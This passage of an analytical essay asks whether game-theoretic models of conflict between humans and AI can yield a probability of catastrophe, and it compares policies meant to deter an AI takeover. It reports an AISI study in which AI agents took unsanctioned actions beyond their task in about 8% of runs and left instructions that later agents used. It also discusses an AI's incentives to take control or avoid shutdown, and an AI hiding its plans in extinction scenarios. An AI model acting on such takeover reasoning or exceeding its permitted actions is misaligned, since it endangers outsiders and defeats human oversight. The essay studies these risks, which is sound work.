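| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8% | 5% to 14% |

The overall figure depends on how often AISI tested each model. If every run had used Mythos 5, the same behaviour would have produced a rate of about 21%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left instructions and other material that later agents found and used. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 40 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3% to 21%.

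The conditions made misbehaviour more likely than in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and given the agents internet access, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But that mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

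The 8% figure suggests that at least one unsanctioned action would be almost certain in another 100 independent runs under the same conditions. Using it as the chance of a takeover in each step of a conflict model would be a serious mistake, because a run contains many steps and the actions were small compared with seizing control. Doing so would make a takeover more than 99.9% likely within 100 steps. To turn the rate of unsanctioned actions into a chance of takeover, a modeller would also need to know how often such an action is aimed at lasting control, how often it succeeds, and how often people fail to reverse it.

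AISI's incident provides almost no information about those later stages. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm, although it warns that some attempts failed only because a person was alert. The agents also seem to have been trying to complete the challenge, and AISI could not tell when they understood that their actions were real. Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, which suggests an AI that grants a wish in a way its user never intended. An agent-based model could use the rates in the table for agents facing similarly difficult tasks with similarly weak safeguards, but it should give each kind of AI its own rate.

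## Can these models support a probability of catastrophe?

Conflict models cannot support a probability of catastrophe by themselves. A conflict model shows what two sides would do in a situation the modeller has described. To turn it into a probability of catastrophe, someone also has to estimate how likely that situation is, what values the inputs might take, which equilibrium the sides would play, and how likely the model is to be wrong. These estimates can easily affect the probability more than the model does. The main surveys, forecasts and risk calculations for AI do not use conflict models to produce their figures. The models are better suited to comparing policies, although some of those comparisons depend on the payoffs the modeller assumes.

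### From a model to a number

Goldstein considers only AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Suppose there is a 30% chance that such systems will exist for long enough to matter, a 20% chance of war if they do, and a 50% chance that the war would end in catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of catastrophe from such a war.

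But suppose there is also a 10% chance that misaligned AI will become far stronger than humanity too quickly for the model to apply, and a 50% chance of catastrophe in that case. This adds 5 percentage points, so most of the 8% total comes from a situation the model does not cover.

An analyst must also assign probabilities to a model's inputs. In Saklakov's takeover model, suppose the chance of shutdown per step is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and a takeover could lose the AI anything from 0 to 100 steps' worth of reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the AI would gain by taking over in 49% of cases. If the loss could be as high as 200 steps' worth, the figure falls to 24%, and nobody has evidence that favours either range.

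The analyst also has to decide how the inputs are related. Suppose the chance of shutdown is either 0.1% or 10%, the cost is either 50 or 150, and each value is equally likely. The AI gains by taking over only if the chance of shutdown is high and the cost is low. The probability of this is 25% if the inputs are independent, 50% if a high chance of shutdown always comes with a low cost, and zero if the two never occur together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas as a tool for describing such relationships, but the analyst still has to know what the relationships are.

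Many conflict games have more than one equilibrium, so a forecast also needs a rule for choosing between them. In Goldstein's game about limited and total war, the chance of total war is zero if both sides choose the equilibrium that pays them more. If each side chooses at random, as in the game's third equilibrium, both escalate 25% of the time and at least one does so 75% of the time. Choosing the risk-dominant equilibrium does not settle the matter, because the two equilibria in which neither side randomizes tie on that measure.

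*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) has the same problem in its game between two countries that could agree to pause AI development. Under some conditions, both countries could keep the agreement, but racing each other is still an equilibrium under those same conditions.

### How likely is the model to be wrong?

A calculated probability is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard formula. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

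P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

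Suppose a conflict model gives a 2% chance of catastrophe, an analyst has 30% confidence in the model, and the analyst would otherwise put the chance at 20%. The combined estimate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20%, or 14.6%. Of this, 14 percentage points come from the analyst's other beliefs and only 0.6 from the model. If the model had given 0% or 100%, the combined estimate would have been 14% or 44%, respectively.

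Ord and colleagues think this correction matters mostly when the calculated risk is tiny. In one of their examples, it raises a 10% risk only to 10.001%. But that assumes the argument is very likely to be sound. With only 30% confidence in a model, the correction can be large at any level of risk. It can also lower an estimate, as it does here if the model gives 100%.

Ord and colleagues judge whether an argument is sound by assessing its theory, model and calculations separately. In this field, the theory might be that both sides choose whatever best serves their goals. The model might add that there are two players who know each other's payoffs. If the theory has an 80% chance of being adequate, the model has a 40% chance of being adequate given that theory, and the calculations have a 95% chance of being correct, the argument has about a 30% chance of being sound.

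Ord and colleagues use "adequate" to mean accurate enough for the purpose. A two-player game may be adequate for showing how fear could cause a war but not for estimating how often it would. Calculation errors are the easiest to find, because other people can redo the mathematics, but they are still common. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, and several of the conflict papers discussed above contain slips in formulas or tables.

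A second argument can reduce the uncertainty if it is independent of the first. If two models each have a 70% chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, there is a 49% chance that both are flawed. But if both would fail for the same reason, such as treating all AI systems as one player, the chance remains 70%. Most of the conflict models share assumptions like this one, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

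### Surveys and forecasting panels

A probability like the 20% in the example usually comes from expert opinion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports how 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Goldstein cites the survey as showing a median of at least 10%, which does not match the answers to this question.

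Kauk notes that the estimates of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and experts on the risks also differ, by roughly a factor of ten. Some forecasters may have conflict models in mind when they answer, but the survey question does not require one. The question also covers every way AI could cause a catastrophe, including ones that involve no fight with an AI, so even a perfect model of war between humans and AI would answer only part of it.

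Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, varying much less than the researchers' answers did. But the models' answers are not independent of one another. Kauk suspects that they largely repeat what people have written, and 18% of the explanations mentioned sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters. Averaging these answers with the survey would therefore probably count some of the same opinions twice.

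According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating a probability of doom, and each estimate reflects one person's judgement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

### Breaking the risk into steps

Some researchers divide the risk into steps and give each one a probability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) does this for the claim that misaligned AI will permanently disempower humanity. According to the summary in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the steps include highly capable AI becoming possible and affordable to build, some misaligned systems seeking power, and their power-seeking growing until all of humanity has lost control.

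Each step's probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The product is sensitive to small changes that all go in the same direction. Lowering the probability of each of five steps from 80% to 60% reduces the product from 33% to 8%. Carlsmith warns that the probabilities are subjective and that the claims they apply to are imprecise.

Conflict models could help with some of these steps. Saklakov's formula is relevant to whether an AI would gain by seeking power, and contest models are relevant to whether it would win. Carlsmith does not use them this way, and tries not to rely on models that treat an AI as maximising a utility function, as most conflict models do.

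Growiec and Prettner divide the probability of doom into four parts, but say they know of no expert estimates for any of them. They use rough guesses loosely connected to the overall figures that experts have given. This means working backwards from the overall probability, which many different sets of guesses would fit. For example, four parts at 56% each multiply to about 10%, but so do three at 100% followed by one at 10%. The two versions would suggest very different priorities, because only one part is uncertain in the second.

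Gan also assumes a probability of catastrophe instead of deriving one. In the main scenario, Gan sets the chance that unrestrained AI development ends in catastrophe at 75%. This figure is a judgement taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries 25%, and states that the figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. A reader who saw only the results might think the model had produced these probabilities.

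### Risk models without a conflict game

Quantitative risk models are more systematic. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) chooses scenarios in which attackers use AI and breaks each into linked events. It first estimates the risk with little or no AI, using past cases, threat intelligence and expert review. It then uses evidence such as AI test scores to estimate how much AI would change each part of the risk. Finally, a computer draws thousands of random values for the uncertain inputs and calculates a range of results.

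The method can start from decades of cyberattacks by people, while conflict modellers have no comparable starting point. However, the steps described do not include a strategic opponent, so the attacker does not change plans in response to the defender. A conflict game could add these responses, but only if the researchers could estimate both sides' payoffs.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests combining detailed scenarios with the compound Poisson process, a model that insurers use. This process treats harmful events as arriving at random at a fixed average rate, each with its own random loss. For example, if a disaster happens on average once every 50 years, there is an 18% chance of at least one disaster within ten years. The simplest version assumes that past events do not affect the rate. If the bargaining models are right, that would be a poor assumption for a conflict with AI, because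 the risk would change as one side grew stronger.

Researchers have done less of this work for the kind of catastrophe that conflict models describe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that discussions of a sudden loss of control tend to focus more on preventing or aligning superintelligent AI than on concrete scenarios and risk models. The Singapore Consensus recommends measuring how well AI systems could undermine human control, how often they try to, and how likely each control strategy is to succeed. These measurements could eventually provide better inputs for conflict models.

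Another option is to use risk indicators instead of a probability. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three of them from models of populations and ecosystems. An indicator can show that a danger is growing even if nobody knows how large it is.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

RAND researchers asked whether an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity could do it, but not whether an AI would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tested it against three dangers.

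| Danger | What the team concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Even all of the more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors |
| Engineered diseases | Extinction is plausible, but the AI would also have to reach people who had isolated themselves |
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would be |

Extinction is a demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The disease would have to kill 99.9999% of people to leave only about 8,000.

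The team also concluded that an AI would need to do four things to succeed: adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that created the danger, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society collapsed. Most conflict models leave out the last requirement, although it affects whether an AI would want to win.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would not need a special weapon if it had already taken control. It could order some people to kill others, and it would have no reason to hurry. This is a good objection if a takeover comes first, because survivors in remote places would not stay safe for long. The objection does not show that an AI could take control, or that it would want to kill everyone afterwards.

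The disagreement also shows why it matters which outcome a probability refers to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment. RAND studied only extinction, while the survey question combined extinction with disempowerment. A person could consistently give a low probability for extinction and a high probability for the survey's combined outcome.

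### Are rough numbers better than none?

Vermeer's team doubted that probability forecasts of extinction were useful for making policy or reducing risk, and its recommendations do not depend on such forecasts. Reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting powerful greenhouse gases and watching for new diseases would make people safer whether the threat came from AI or from other people.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records the stronger view that nobody can give a valid probability of an AI catastrophe, because that would require past cases and a known mechanism. This is a fair warning against treating a guess like a measured accident rate. But people often have to make decisions about things that have never happened. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had to judge the danger without large statistical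 trials. It argues that when people cannot avoid a choice, rough expert judgements are all they have.

Someone who declines to give a probability of catastrophe still has to judge how likely it is. Vermeer also argues against shutting down AI development, saying that people should not give up its benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". That conclusion would be hard to defend if the chance of catastrophe were 50%, so it assumes that the chance is much lower.

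A decision may not require an exact figure. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the cost of a safety measure, the measure is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who estimates the reduction at 1 point and someone who estimates it at 10 can therefore agree to adopt the measure.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, avoids probabilities in a different way, by asking only whether a danger is plausible enough to investigate. Bales compares this with NASA, which studies how a mission could fail without first proving that it will. The danger is that several harms from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, make one another worse until they cause a catastrophe. Bales assumes that no AI has an unlimited desire for resources, so the catastrophe could happen even if humans and AI never fought.

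Formal models are better than surveys or verbal arguments for finding exactly where people disagree. If one person gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and another gives 50%, the figures alone don't explain the difference. If both use the same model, they might find that they disagree only about whether a takeover would succeed, and look for evidence about that. Readers can also use the formulas to find assumptions that the authors did not notice, such as how much a surprise attack must destroy before a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

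A precise result can hide how uncertain its inputs are. Gan calculates that two countries could sustain a pause in AI development for 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, they could sustain it for 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, they could not sustain it at all. Gan explains that these figures follow from chosen inputs and do not estimate how long a treaty would last, but they are easy to quote without that caveat.

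### Do policy rankings survive?

A model with uncertain payoffs could still be useful if the same policy worked best whatever the payoffs were. As one test, the next table compares two policies in Saklakov's model, one that halves the chance of shutdown and one that doubles the cost of a takeover. Both start from a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step. Each number is how much more the AI would get by taking over than by cooperating, so a policy prevents a takeover if it makes the number negative.

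| Original cost of takeover | No policy | Halve the chance of shutdown | Double the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.7 | 22.1 | 28.7 |
| 20 | 28.7 | 12.1 | 8.7 |
| 30 | 18.7 | 2.1 | −11.3 |
| 40 | 8.7 | −7.9 | −31.3 |

Halving the chance of shutdown weakens the AI's incentive more than doubling the cost does if the original cost is below about 16.6, and less if it is above that. In every row, though, doubling the cost is at least as good at preventing a takeover.

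This second ranking is fairly robust. If a takeover would also increase the AI's reward per step by half, and the original cost is 60, doubling the cost would still prevent the takeover, but halving the chance of shutdown would not. The ranking reverses if the chance of shutdown starts at 0.1%, but only when the original cost is between about 3.7 and 4. The comparison leaves out how difficult each policy would be to carry out, which could matter more than any of these results.

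Salib and Goldstein's preference for contract rights over a right not to be deleted is less robust. Suppose lasting trade is worth 5,200 to each side, while peace is still worth 3,000 and mutual attack 1,000.

| Payoff from a surprise attack | Can a right not to be deleted prevent war? | Can contract rights prevent war? |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | No | Yes, if each side is at least 37% confident that the other will trade |
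| 5,000 | Yes | Yes, if each side is at least 83% confident |
| 5,500 | Yes | No |

Contract rights are the better policy in the first row but the worse one in the last, although both rows begin with a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs alone therefore do not support a general ranking. Salib and Goldstein also prefer contract rights because they think people would be less likely to repeal them.

Gan's results are also mixed. In every variation that begins with some time to respond to cheating, that time shrinks during a pause because computing power keeps growing. Cheaper monitoring therefore looks useful across a wide range of inputs. But rules that slow only the leading country's companies can raise the risk for the world if the rival country keeps racing, even though they reduce the leading country's own risk of causing a catastrophe.

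The best time for an agreement also depends on the inputs. In Gan's main example, the two countries could sustain a pause from the start. If the game uses the risks from the 75% scenario, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart development after catching its rival cheating. Its threat to restart is not believable until month 6.1, so the agreement cannot work before then.

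When no policy is best in every case, choosing one requires some judgement about probability, but a rough one may be enough. Suppose humans and AI face either a prisoner's dilemma with a 60% chance of war or a stag hunt with a 20% chance. One policy would cut the chance of war in the prisoner's dilemma to 40%, another would cut it in the stag hunt to 5%, and the government can adopt only one of them. The first policy is better if the probability of a prisoner's dilemma is above about 43%. Two analysts who put that probability at 50% and 90% would estimate the risk of war without either policy at 40% and 56%, but both would choose the first policy.
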